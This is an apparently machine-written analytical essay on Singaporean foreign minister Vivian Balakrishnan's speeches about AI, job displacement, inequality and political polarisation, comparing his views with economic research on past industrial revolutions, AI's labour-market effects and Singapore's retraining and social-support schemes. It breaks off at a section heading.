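# Vivian Balakrishnan on AI, jobs and the social disruption of the digital revolution

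## Balakrishnan and his account of technological revolutions

Vivian Balakrishnan has been Singapore's foreign minister since October 2015. In speeches since at least 2017, he has argued that digital technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) above all, is taking the world through the same sequence as earlier industrial revolutions. A few people master the new technology early and grow very rich. The middle class starts to fear for its jobs and wages, politics polarises, and prosperity spreads only once ordinary people have the skills and tools themselves. He calls the early phase a "Gilded Age", the usual name for the America of Rockefeller and Carnegie, and the later one a "Golden Age".

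Balakrishnan was a doctor before he entered politics. According to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs biography *Dr. Vivian Balakrishnan*, he specialised in ophthalmology, became medical director of the Singapore National Eye Centre in 1999 and chief executive of Singapore General Hospital in 2000, and has sat in Parliament since 2001. From 2014 to 2021 he was also minister in charge of Smart Nation, Singapore's programme to use digital technology in government, the economy and daily life. The Prime Minister's Office profile *Dr Vivian BALAKRISHNAN* credits him with leading the work on a national digital identity and on the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. Josephine Teo took over Smart Nation in May 2021, in a reshuffle the Prime Minister's Office announced in *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (April 2021)* (2021). In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's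 Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (2026), Balakrishnan introduced himself as "a retired eye surgeon" and described the AI assistant he had put together at home.

As foreign minister, Balakrishnan talks about jobs because Singapore depends on an open world economy, with trade worth more than three times its GDP, and voters in other countries can close that economy down. If governments neglect jobs at home, he told the retired American general H.R. McMaster in July 2026, "you will get a rebellion against globalisation and free trade" (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's interview* (2026)). He thinks this has already happened in the United States. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's remarks at the opening panel* (2025), given at a Bloomberg forum, he said America had turned from underwriter of the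 trading system to "disruptor-in-chief" because its middle class sees rust belts and stagnant incomes around it. He made the same link in Parliament in February 2026, when he declared the post-war order effectively over (The Online Citizen's *Vivian Balakrishnan* (2026) covers the speech).

### The sequence, step by step

Balakrishnan gave his fullest account of technological revolutions on 28 January 2019, at a conference of the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank. The ministry published the speech as *Edited Transcript of Dialogue and Question and Answer Session* (2019). He began with the steam engines of Savery, Newcomen and Watt, which replaced human and animal muscle with fossil fuel. Factories could now mass-produce what craftsmen had made by hand, and owning capital became "far more lucrative than just owning land". Workers moved to the cities, and political power moved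 from landowners to the owners of capital. Early factory owners exploited their workers, and he traced trade unions and the European welfare state to the backlash. He also traced Britain's empire to steam, because industrial Britain wanted raw materials and markets and so strengthened its navy and set up outposts. One was at Singapore, where Raffles had landed 200 years to the day before the speech.

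His next case is Henry Ford's moving assembly line, which he says cut the time to produce a car from 12 hours to 2 hours and 30 minutes. (Histories of Ford's Highland Park plant usually give a steeper fall for the chassis alone, from about twelve and a half hours to 93 minutes.) Cars became cheaper and Ford's well-paid workers could buy them, so mass production and mass consumption reinforced each other. Wealth was still concentrated at the top. He places the Gilded Age and its "Robber Barons" in this period, and treats fascism and communism as reactions to the lopsided accumulation of capital. In his account, economic rivalry and political miscalculation then "sowed the seeds for the two World Wars".

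In Balakrishnan's account, the middle class flourished only after 1945. The United States had come out of the war with an enormous technological lead and, he says, had around 40% of world GDP in 1960, which gave it good reason to write and uphold the rules of an open trading system. It also paid for the education of returning soldiers through the G.I. Bill of 1944 and helped rebuild western Europe through the Marshall Plan. In *2nd Raffles Dialogue On Human Well-Being And Security* (2017), Balakrishnan said that these two programmes and decolonisation together served to "commoditise" the new technologies. This matters to his argument because fortunes like Rockefeller's in oil or Carnegie's in steel come from mastering something before others do. Once the know-how is cheap and common, being early is less of an advantage and many more people can earn a living from the technology.

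### From "digital oligarchs" to a new G.I. Bill

That September 2017 speech, which he gave as Smart Nation minister, already contains most of his historical account. He spoke of "what some people call the Fourth Industrial Revolution", meaning simultaneous advances in AI, robotics, gene editing and new materials, among other things. He compared a new class of "digital oligarchs" (Gates, Brin, Page, Zuckerberg and Bezos) with Carnegie and Rockefeller. Balakrishnan was fairly confident about the pattern, which he said history had repeated many times. He saw the task as diagnosing it correctly and recreating the happy ending, but he was more cautious about the result, saying "it's possible, but it's not inevitable".

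By June 2018 he preferred the plainer term "digital revolution". In *Smart Nation Innovations Week Gala Dinner 2018*, a speech to the technology industry, Balakrishnan (2018) called the passage from Gilded Age to Golden Age the "key political challenge for every society" and hoped that Singapore could "smoothly glide" from one to the other. He mentioned the war only to date the boom that followed, which he described as a time of "prosperity with wealth redistribution". That phrase implies a larger role for the state than providing skills.

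Less than eight months later, in a January 2019 speech as foreign minister, Balakrishnan added the wars to his account. The speech centres on what he called a "chain of causality" from digital disruption to fractious domestic politics to a fractured world order. He argued that machine learning shifts income towards the companies that hold the data and away from people whose skills it replaces, including, he expected, white-collar workers. Some of those who lose out turn right, against immigrants and trade, and others turn left, towards radical redistribution. The political centre shrinks, and a country without a domestic consensus stops supporting an international system that requires it to stay open. Meanwhile, the great powers compete to master the technology first, because early mastery brings military power as well as money.

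His argument is ambitious, and its middle steps are the weaker ones. He said in the same speech that Western blue-collar workers had been losing ground for 30 years through automation and the movement of jobs overseas, while machine learning had "only really taken off in the last two or three years". So the populism of 2016 to 2019 can hardly have been a reaction to AI. He was describing an older backlash against globalisation and automation, and forecasting that AI would make it worse.

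Balakrishnan returned to the G.I. Bill at a business forum on China in September 2025. According to the *Transcript Of Minister For Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Fireside Chat* (2025) from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he asked how long it would take to get from the Gilded Age to "a new G.I. Bill based on education". He did not propose a law or specify a cost or country, but he said that a more productive middle class makes the economy grow, and then people need not squabble over whether the present generation or the next carries the public debt. Earlier in the conversation, he had listed what he saw as the lessons of history, including that technological and economic upheaval tends to come with war.

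In 2026 he described the advantage of capital more starkly. He told McMaster that the world was entering "a new gilded age" in which the owners of capital and ideas earn outsized returns compared with labour, and that AI was a bigger step than electricity. He also turned his one-way causal chain of 2019 into a loop. In August, Balakrishnan (2026), in *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's speech*, started from the rivalry between states, which shapes how technology develops and spreads. Technology then reshapes societies and their politics, and bad domestic politics makes the rivalry worse. The loop is probably more realistic than the chain, but it makes technology less clearly the first cause. By October he was using an older comparison than the robber barons. Chee (2026), in *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*, reported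 him comparing today's technology giants with the British and Dutch East India companies, which raised armies and governed territory. He added that he hoped today's giants were not the same.

### How well the history fits

Much of this holds up, though historians support his account of the Gilded Age more firmly than his account of how it ended.

The economic historian Robert Allen, in "Engels' Pause" (2009), found that British output per worker rose by about 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by about 12%. Profits' share of national income rose at the expense of labour and land. After about 1840 wages caught up, and for the rest of the century they grew at least as fast as output. Some historians, including Gregory Clark, read the wage records more optimistically, but a long lag between productivity and pay is a credible finding, and it matches the lag Balakrishnan describes.

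Allen's explanation of why wages caught up complicates Balakrishnan's account. In Allen's model, new machines first raise the demand for capital, which raises profits. Owners reinvest those profits until there is enough capital for wages to rise in step with productivity. This process doesn't require a programme like the G.I. Bill. Parliament did not pass England's first national law on elementary schooling until 1870, a generation after wages began to catch up. If Allen is right, broad gains can arrive without a broad spread of formal skills, and they can take sixty years.

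The best evidence for the education step comes from the United States. In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz explain the pay gap between more and less educated workers as the outcome of a race between technology, which raises the demand for skilled people, and schooling, which raises the supply. The gap narrows when supply grows faster than demand, as it did for much of the first half of the twentieth century. It widened again from about 1980, after the growth in Americans' schooling had slowed. This is close to what Balakrishnan believes. But the great expansion of schooling they describe was the high school movement, in which local communities built and paid for secondary schools. The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from less than a tenth in 1910 to about half by 1940, so the G.I. Bill added to an expansion that was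 already well under way.

His remedy also does not match his later diagnosis. Goldin and Katz explain differences in pay among workers, but the inequality Balakrishnan described to McMaster is between workers and the owners of capital, and more schooling would not obviously do much about that. Garekar (2026), in *What the West misses when it judges China's dogged AI pursuit*, covered a September 2026 conversation between Balakrishnan and the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd. One of them, though the article leaves unclear which, raised the worry that an AI company can make huge productivity gains without hiring thousands of people or raising wages. Ford needed a great many workers, so this is a serious problem for anyone who expects his bargain to be repeated.

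Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson would say that Ford's bargain was never automatic. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that new technology raises wages broadly only if it creates new tasks for people as well as automating old ones, and if workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of what they produce. They credit the post-war boom to industries that kept generating work and to strong unions. Ford's own history fits their argument. The company doubled pay to five dollars a day in 1914 largely because men kept quitting the line, and it held out against a union contract until 1941. Balakrishnan mentions the high wages but not how workers got them. Acemoglu is also wary of relying on education, or at least of whom it has served. On the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Capitalisn't*, he talks about a system that abandoned the working class in favour of a college-educated elite.

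Balakrishnan has a partial answer. He names unions and the welfare state among the things the last industrial revolution produced, and in July 2026 he added new laws to protect employees and the environment. He has also acted on the idea. In 2014 he started Singapore's Progressive Wage Model for cleaners, which raised their pay and improved their terms of employment. But one can accept his whole sequence of events and still disagree with him about the role these institutions played. He treats them mostly as a reaction, part of how societies cope with the disruption, and attributes the Golden Age itself to the spread of skills and tools. Acemoglu and Johnson see them as a large part of why there was a Golden Age at all.

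His dates are loose too. The American Gilded Age belongs to the late nineteenth century and Ford's moving assembly line to 1913, so the line cannot have produced the robber barons. And if he means the steam revolution, a Golden Age in 1945 came most of two centuries later. The economist Carlota Perez has a tidier version with almost the same vocabulary. In 2018 Balakrishnan said of the later phase "This is termed the Golden Age", without saying by whom. He tends to run the technological revolutions together, while Perez counts several and gives each its own "Gilded Age" bubble, recession and "Golden Age". In her account, Britain's railway mania led to the Victorian boom, and the roaring twenties led to the post-war boom. She places the Golden Age of Carnegie's steel era before 1914, in the Belle Époque and the Progressive Era.

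Perez would also disagree with Balakrishnan about AI. He calls it a new industrial revolution, whereas she describes it, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2024), as a key development within the information technology revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s, perhaps its third leap. The difference matters because, on her view, the Gilded Age is already decades old and what is missing is mainly political will. She writes in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* that the future may be "golden, gilded or recessive", depending on the choices governments and societies make.

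Two world wars lie between Balakrishnan's Gilded Age and his Golden Age, and this is the most uncomfortable feature of his scheme. He acknowledges the wars but does not dwell on them. Yet the G.I. Bill was a law for soldiers, the Marshall Plan rebuilt what the war had wrecked, and America's dominance owed a great deal to the ruin of other countries. The historian Walter Scheidel goes further in *The Great Leveler* (2017), arguing that mass warfare itself caused much of the fall in income inequality through destruction, inflation and heavy taxes. On that reading, the spread of skills accompanied the levelling but was not its main cause. Perez's scheme does help Balakrishnan here, because if she is right about the Victorian boom, at least one Golden Age arrived without a world war before it, although Europe did have the revolutions of 1848.

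Balakrishnan's best peaceful example is probably Singapore. By his figures, its GDP per head rose from US$500 in 1965 to more than US$50,000 some 53 years later. It grew by inviting in foreign companies that brought technology and access to markets, while most newly independent countries were trying to replace imports. Skills and tools spread quickly to people who had not invented them. But this happened within an open order that the United States had built after winning a war, and in August 2026 Balakrishnan told an audience of teachers and old boys that this age is over.

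## What he expects AI to do to jobs, inequality and politics

In his January 2019 speech, almost four years before ChatGPT was released, Balakrishnan said that automation had taken many blue-collar jobs and that machine learning "could also make many white-collar jobs redundant". He has returned to the subject several times since, and his view of how hard the problem is has varied a lot.

### The 2019 forecast

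Balakrishnan bases his forecast on a difference between ordinary automation and machine learning. Ordinary automation follows rules written by a programmer, so it can only take over work that somebody can spell out in advance, whereas machine learning picks up patterns from data. He gave the example of the board game Go, which has more combinations of moves than the universe has atoms, far too many for a rule-based program to work through. Google's AlphaGo learned to play it and beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Pattern recognition, he argued, is also the basis of vision, listening, speaking, translation and cognition. Office work consists largely of these, so the difficulty of writing down rules for what a lawyer or an analyst does no longer protects those jobs much.

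He also expected machine translation to increase competition from workers abroad. Google had moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and he thought most of his audience had not noticed how much better it had become. He estimated that about a billion people spoke English well enough to do useful technical work. Without the language barrier, he said, "you can easily double or triple that number". Unlike jobs lost to automation, these jobs would still exist, but people in other countries would do them.

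There is some evidence that the mechanism is real. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found that eBay's introduction of a better translation system raised exports on the platform by about 11%. But those exports were goods, and hiring an accountant in another country also takes trust, overlapping working hours and often a local licence. Two or three billion is therefore better read as an upper limit on the number of possible rivals than as a forecast of how many will compete.

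Balakrishnan accepted that new jobs would come, but he worried that they would not come "fast enough to replace the old jobs". He did not predict permanent mass unemployment. He gave neither a rate of job loss nor a date, which makes the forecast hard to refute. The worry is still sensible, because an economy can replace every job it loses within ten years and leave many fifty-year-olds out of work in the meantime, which could affect how they vote.

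Balakrishnan argued that AI's effect on jobs would weaken mainstream parties, because they depend on a middle class that expects to do reasonably well under existing arrangements. AI threatened the office workers who still had that expectation. People who lost it would want different arrangements but disagree about which, so the centre would lose voters to the right and the left at once. He gave a universal basic income as an example of what the left would demand.

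Research supports much of this, at least for factory workers. *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), by David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi, looked at American counties that faced more competition from Chinese imports. Counties with white majorities became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, the others became more likely to elect liberal Democrats, and moderate Democrats lost out in both. This is very close to what Balakrishnan describes. European evidence on robots is more one-sided. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) found that, across 13 western European countries, people whose jobs were more vulnerable to industrial robots gave more support to the radical right. Neither study covers office workers who lose their jobs to software. These workers have more education and different politics to begin with, so it would be a guess to say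 they will react the same way.

### Why he called jobs "almost easy"

In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, Balakrishnan told an American technology summit by video that people were excited about generative AI, which produces text and images, but that something bigger was coming "sooner than people realise". He meant AI agents with what he called transactional ability, which could negotiate, buy and sell, and persuade and mobilise people. He sorted the consequences into three levels, according to the transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

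He put jobs at the lowest level, along with skills, education, training and infrastructure. "That is almost easy", he said, adding that it was not trivial "but you can do that". He put democratic politics next. He thought an agent that can tailor a message to each group of voters, deliver it and organise the people who respond would upend democracy as we know it and make the existing dysfunction much worse. He put nuclear deterrence at the top, because weapons systems increasingly act without a human pulling the trigger, while a president still needs as much time to think as before.

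He seems to have ranked the levels partly by how much damage they could do and partly by whether governments know how to respond. For jobs, governments have a partial answer, which is to train people to be "masters of the tools". Every rich country has schools, a labour ministry and a budget for this, and Singapore also has a national training programme and fiscal surpluses. No government has comparable means of dealing with persuasive software's influence on voters.

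This fits his 2019 worry only in part. The two statements do not contradict each other outright, because retraining can work and still be too slow. But his 2019 worry was entirely about speed, and when he said in 2023 that agents were arriving early, he did not ask whether training could keep up with them. If jobs really are almost easy, a competent government can stop the sequence he described in 2019 at its first step, and the centre need not collapse.

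In Balakrishnan's 2019 account, AI affected politics through the labour market, by making people poorer or more afraid. His 2023 version says it could influence voters directly, whether or not they had lost anything. A country might therefore retrain everybody successfully and still find its democracy in trouble.

### Jobs return to the centre

Balakrishnan's next substantial statement came in August 2025, at a forum of the Singapore Institute of International Affairs. In *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Keynote Dialogue* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said AI had the potential to make some workers more productive and "to make some work redundant", and that it would feed on itself and accelerate. His use of "some" is more careful than anything in the 2019 speech, but his point about acceleration matters more. A nursing or engineering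 course takes about as long as it ever did, so the faster the technology moves, the more likely a worker is to finish training for a job that has changed in the meantime.

Good evidence supports the first half of that statement. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most and the best agents gained little, apparently because the assistant shared what the best agents already knew.

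Most of Balakrishnan's remarks in 2026 add little about jobs. In a television interview in February, he mentioned "the impact on jobs, the risks to societies" without elaborating, according to the transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. His May speech to AI engineers was about professionals getting more done with AI tools, and he did not discuss who might lose work.

Balakrishnan goes further in two statements. In one, at a CNBC event in April, he warned that if AI brings "jobless but blustery" growth, a political revolution will follow (*Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Fireside Chat with Steve Sedgwick*, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). His remedy was to distribute growth so that most people feel they have good prospects for jobs and wages. The warning is stronger than the claim that new jobs will arrive late, because jobless growth means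 the economy does well and the jobs do not come. That is hard to reconcile with calling the jobs problem almost easy.

In August 2026 Balakrishnan told an audience of teachers and former pupils that AI could now emulate many higher cognitive functions and perhaps surpass them. He also said that nobody can predict what the new jobs will be "even five years from now", and reasonably concluded that schools should teach judgment and openness to change. But that uncertainty is a problem for the 2023 ranking, because a government can't know what to train people for if it doesn't know what the jobs will be. He expected new divisions by wealth, generation and identity, and thought people would feel insecure when change was happening "to them and not with them".

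Meanwhile Balakrishnan had become less sure that technology was the main cause of domestic discontent. In August 2017 he told Bloomberg "don't blame trade", because the technological revolution was "the real game in town" (*The end of the liberal world order*). In April 2026 he told security officials that domestic discontent had driven the rejection of globalisation and that new technologies "accelerate these disruptive changes" (*Opening Address by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, 2026). On CNBC the next day he traced that discontent to inequality, jobs and rust belts, which he called outcomes of "Globalisation 1.0". The later account, in which technology accelerates disruption rather than causing it, fits the dates better, but it also makes the populism of the past decade weaker evidence for what AI will do.

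In the same April speech, Balakrishnan described how digital technology affects politics directly, rather than through job losses. Social media companies, he said, earn money from attention, and outrage is the easiest way to get it. He compared them with tobacco companies that knew their product was both harmful and addictive. Anyone with a repugnant opinion can now find others who share it, and he expected AI-made video to make it even harder to agree on what has happened. In July, according to a transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he told McMaster that such polarisation was arguably "one of the fundamental threats to democracy", because people who cannot agree on facts cannot compromise. Balakrishnan has never said how much of the polarisation he attributes to lost work and how much to the internet. The difference matters because better jobs would only help with polarisation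 caused by lost work.

### What the labour market shows so far

The best-known evidence for the 2019 forecast comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compares workers of the same age within the same firms, so that firm-wide cuts don't distort the result. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Among software developers of that age, it fell by nearly 20% from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them, and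 pay hardly changed.

AI may not be the only reason. American interest rates started to rise in March 2022, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found a similar pattern after leaving out technology firms and computing jobs, which makes the pandemic hiring a less likely explanation. Comparing workers within the same firm does not fully rule out the effect of interest rates, because a firm that is short of money may stop taking on trainees in its office jobs first.

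By contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the 11 exposed Danish occupations they studied in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. They surveyed 25,000 workers, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers, in late 2023 and 2024. They then linked the answers to official records and compared changes in pay and hours between workers who had taken up chatbots and those who had not. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

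These findings can be reconciled because the Danish survey went to people who already had jobs. Its estimates for individual workers would largely miss graduates whom nobody hired, and the American losses seem to be concentrated among them. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger examined some 285,000 American firms and found that those adopting generative AI cut junior staff mainly by hiring fewer of them, with little sign of extra dismissals. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of the AI company Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed American workers since late 2022, but they found tentative signs that workers aged 22 to 25 were having more trouble getting into exposed occupations.

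Balakrishnan was probably right about which kind of work AI would reach. He was wrong, so far, if he meant that large numbers of established white-collar workers would have lost their jobs by now. Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners, even though beginners were the workers AI helped most in the customer-support study. A 23-year-old who never starts a career is different from the displaced worker in his 2019 story, but would fit the generational divide he mentioned in August 2026 quite well. Most of this evidence is about chatbots, while his warning since 2023 has been about agents, which can replace a longer stretch of somebody's work.

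The data are less informative about inequality. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains showed up in their pay, which is consistent with Balakrishnan's belief that the owners of capital are taking the rest. But the gains were small, and some of the saved time may have benefited neither workers nor owners. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, reported the view of the Nobel laureate Michael Spence that AI's transformation of the economy might barely register in the statistics but could still widen wealth inequality. That is plausible, since payroll records don't show who owns the shares. The prediction is also convenient, because a lack of evidence would not count against it.

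Singapore's official figures have been good. In February the Ministry of Manpower told Parliament, in *Written Answer to PQ on Safeguarding jobs amid AI-driven automation* (2026), that resident employment had grown faster in 2025 than in 2024. In March the Ministry of Manpower (2026) reported that vacancies still outnumbered jobseekers and that more than four in ten vacancies were entry-level jobs for professionals, managers, executives and technicians (PMETs). More than eight in ten of the 2025 university graduates had found work by December, about the same as the year before. The ministry called the graduate market resilient, "at least for now". Petir, the magazine of the governing People's Action Party, reports that entry-level PMET jobs rose from 31,000 in June 2025 to 39,000 in September, but one quarter is too short to show a trend. In his National Day message in August 2026, Prime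 Minister Lawrence Wong spoke of continued job creation, People Matters reported.

These numbers are evidence against a general collapse of white-collar work in Singapore. But national totals can rise while beginners in a few exposed occupations do badly, as happened in the United States, so the numbers don't rule out the same pattern in Singapore. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in sales still counts as employed. In October Wong worried that AI might break the "bottom rung" of the career ladder, according to CNA's *Singapore government worried AI may break 'bottom rung' of career ladder* (2026). Beginners learn by doing routine work, and he warned against automating away that learning along with the work.

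The government has also stopped promising that growth will create enough jobs. Tan See Leng, a minister for trade and industry whose portfolio is growth, said on 26 August 2026 that AI and automation may let firms produce more with fewer workers. Liang (2026) reports in *AI will drive Singapore's economic growth, but may not fuel job creation* that, according to Tan, Singapore could "no longer assume that growth will automatically create the same number" or types of jobs as before. Tan gave no estimate, and this is more a planning assumption than a finding, but it is close to the jobless growth Balakrishnan had warned about in April.

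Less than two weeks later, the health minister, Ong Ye Kung, was calmer, telling a forum that AI was replacing certain tasks and not entire jobs (CNA, *AI replacing certain tasks, but not entire jobs*, 2026). He and Tan could both be right. If AI does a third of the tasks of a six-person team, and there is no extra work to fill the time, the employer needs only four people, so two lose their jobs even though every job title remains.

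## What he thinks governments should do

Balakrishnan's speeches since 2017 recommend much the same policies, though he has never set out a formal programme. He argues that a small country should adopt new technology early because it cannot keep the technology out. Adoption disrupts jobs, so the government should help adults retrain throughout their careers. Retraining takes time and doesn't work for everyone, so people also need financial support. He thinks prosperity spreads only when ordinary people have the tools, so he would put more effort into getting everyone to use AI than into building the most advanced models. Other ministers now run most of the schemes he cites.

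### Why he rejects walls

In September 2017 Balakrishnan called Singapore a price-taker, meaning it is too small and open to influence the world economy and must adapt to it. He therefore wanted the country to take advantage of the new technologies "rather than to try to insulate ourselves". Sixteen months later he said that Singapore could not build walls to shelter its people, because hiding from inevitable change "is not a survival strategy".

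This argument is convincing for Singapore. It sells mainly to foreigners, who can buy elsewhere, so a firm that keeps its old methods to save jobs will probably lose the orders and then the jobs. The argument is weaker for countries with huge home markets, such as the United States or India, which can keep out a labour-saving technology for a while, with their own consumers paying the higher prices.

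Even Singapore puts some limits on foreigners' access to its labour market. From 2027, firms will have to pay foreign professionals at least S$6,000 a month to get them an Employment Pass, the main professional work visa, according to Singapore Budget's *Building A Resilient & Skilled Workforce*. This makes it harder to replace residents with cheaper foreigners in Singapore, but it does not stop a firm from buying software or hiring somebody in Manila.

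### Retraining adults and reforming universities

In the 2017 speech, Balakrishnan said he expected most graduates to have two or three careers. Education before the first job can't prepare them for all of these, so he wanted training to continue throughout working life. His main example was SkillsFuture, which puts money for courses into every citizen's account, and he said 380,000 Singaporeans had used the programme the year before. He also cited the TechSkills Accelerator, which teaches digital skills to people already in work. In June 2018 he said the government was setting aside another S$145 million for it and extending it to manufacturing and professional services.

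He was harsher about universities. One of his "favourite grouses" was that they still follow a model from the First Industrial Revolution, with academic terms, tenure for life and an independence that lets academics do as they like. This history is doubtful, since universities are centuries older than the Industrial Revolution. He also complained that they may not teach new skills quickly and cheaply enough before students start work.

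Teaching current skills faster has a drawback, though. In *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (2017), Eric Hanushek and colleagues compared workers in 11 countries and found that vocational education helps people get jobs when they are young but tends to worsen their employment prospects later, probably because they adapt less easily. This finding supports Balakrishnan's 2017 call for speed less than his August 2026 view that schools should teach judgment and openness to change.

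Nanyang Technological University plans to bring AI into 40% of its undergraduate courses by 2030, up from 5% today. Half of those courses will teach students to build and manage AI agents, and the other half will use AI to personalise teaching. The plan changes what students learn but does not address most of Balakrishnan's complaints.

Balakrishnan (2025) summed up the economic part of his programme in January of that year, saying in *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan’s Remarks* that Singapore would have to "retool, reskill, reboot our economy". He was discussing whether the country's new leaders would have the people's support when a crisis tested them, and he also appealed for unity and cohesion. He seems to see retraining as part of what holds the country together, as well as a way to raise pay.

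The adult schemes have grown since he first cited them. In 2024 the government started the SkillsFuture Level-Up Programme, which gives citizens aged 40 and over another S$4,000 for courses. Singapore Budget's *Build A Resilient And Skilled Workforce* reports that more than 60,000 people had benefited by the 2026 Budget. Roughly two million citizens are in that age group, though many are retired. The Ministry of Manpower counts 800,000 users of its Career Health tools and programmes, a much broader category.

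The government is also merging its training agency, SkillsFuture Singapore, with its employment agency, Workforce Singapore. The merger is meant to join up career advice, training and job matching, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Partnering businesses and workers to thrive in a changed world* (2026). The government created the two agencies in 2016 by splitting a single one (Civil Service College, *The Evolving SkillsFuture Movement*). The evidence on training suggests that reuniting them is sensible.

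### What the training achieves

Enrolment figures don't show whether anyone earned more or kept a job as a result. *Drivers of Skills Accumulation in Singapore* (Chia, Ang and Lee, 2025), a study from the country's Institute for Adult Learning, followed 2,004 people whom the institute had surveyed in both 2017 and 2021, and compared each person's later situation with their earlier one. This removes the effect of lasting traits, such as ambition, that make some people both train more and earn more. Structured training alone brought no significant wage gain, but it did improve job security and prospects, particularly for workers without a diploma. These workers were less likely to train.

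Their survey covers structured training in general, not only SkillsFuture courses. Its second round took place during the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released, so it can't measure what an AI course is worth now.

Government economists have found larger gains from longer courses. In Singapore, people can build up national work qualifications from short modules. Those who completed modules earned 0.8% more on average in the following year than comparable people who had not trained, while those who finished a full qualification earned 5.8% more, according to People Matters' *Employee Skilling*. Participants in programmes that place people in a new job and train them for it earned 2.5% more in the first year and around 6% more in each of the next four, and they were also more likely to stay employed. Older workers and those outside professional and managerial jobs benefited most.

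These results are compatible with the institute's, because a short course alone does little, while a substantial qualification or training with a job attached does more. People who finish a full qualification may also be unusually determined, so part of the 5.8% may not be due to the course. American experiments had similar results. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues found large, lasting earnings gains from programmes that screen applicants and train them for particular industries, mostly because graduates moved into better-paid kinds of work.

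But even the good results are small next to the damage from losing a career. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their firms shrank earned about 25% less in the long run. A 6% gain doesn't make up for that. The G.I. Bill could pay for years of full-time study, and most SkillsFuture courses don't offer anything close to that. He may be right to believe in skills, but the remedy would have to be much bigger than a course credit.

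### Seat belts on a roller coaster

Besides training, Balakrishnan supports industrial policy and social security. In August 2025 he said that free trade "needs to be complemented by industrial policy and social security", according to the transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By industrial policy he meant setting priorities for the economy, helping it adjust and compensating those who lose out. He said trade negotiators should prepare by understanding the domestic economy. He also said he was trying not to be too gleeful that Americans and Europeans, who used to criticise Singapore for its industrial policy, now have industrial policies themselves.

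Free trade, industrial policy and social security each make up for a weakness in the others. Free trade gives Singapore access to markets but can wipe out an industry there within a few years. Industrial policy helps to build the next industry, but the new jobs may go to different people. Social security supports people between jobs, and an open economy that keeps growing can pay for it.

Balakrishnan compared social support to the seat belts on a rough roller coaster. People need to know that the belts are in place, he said, or they won't be "willing to stay on board". He had used the same image in January 2025. The comparison fits his position, because he wants social support to make disruption bearable enough for voters to accept an open economy, not to slow the disruption or change its direction.

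The idea has precedent in economic research. In *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (1998), Dani Rodrik found that countries more exposed to trade tend to have larger public sectors, and he interpreted the extra spending as insurance against shocks from abroad. Singapore is an exception, with one of the world's most open economies but government spending of less than a fifth of GDP.

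Most of Singapore's support schemes are also tied to work. Gov.sg's *An Economy of the Future that Works for All* (2026) describes the current ones, including the Progressive Wage Model and Workfare, which tops up the incomes of lower-wage workers. SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support gives temporary payments to people who have lost a job involuntarily while they search or train. When it began in April 2025, it paid up to S$6,000 over six months, and only to people who had earned S$5,000 a month or less. Those rules excluded many of the white-collar workers whose anger Balakrishnan fears most. The government is now working on improvements to the scheme.

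*Singapore’s AI push needs a defensive shield to protect workers* (Khanna, 2026) proposed wage insurance for professionals who lose jobs or income to AI. Such insurance typically pays part of the difference in wages when someone has to take a lower-paid job. That would suit a displaced manager better than short-term unemployment benefits, and it still rewards going back to work.

These measures would help little if growth became jobless, because temporary payments end and wage top-ups go only to people with jobs. Universal basic income would avoid both problems, but in 2019 Balakrishnan listed it among the demands of a polarising left and gave no argument against it. In the same speech he promised to adjust social security "in a fiscally sustainable way", so cost is probably part of his objection. He warned of jobless growth in April 2026 but has not said what should replace support tied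 to work, which makes the lack of an argument against universal basic income harder to defend.

### Using AI instead of building the biggest models

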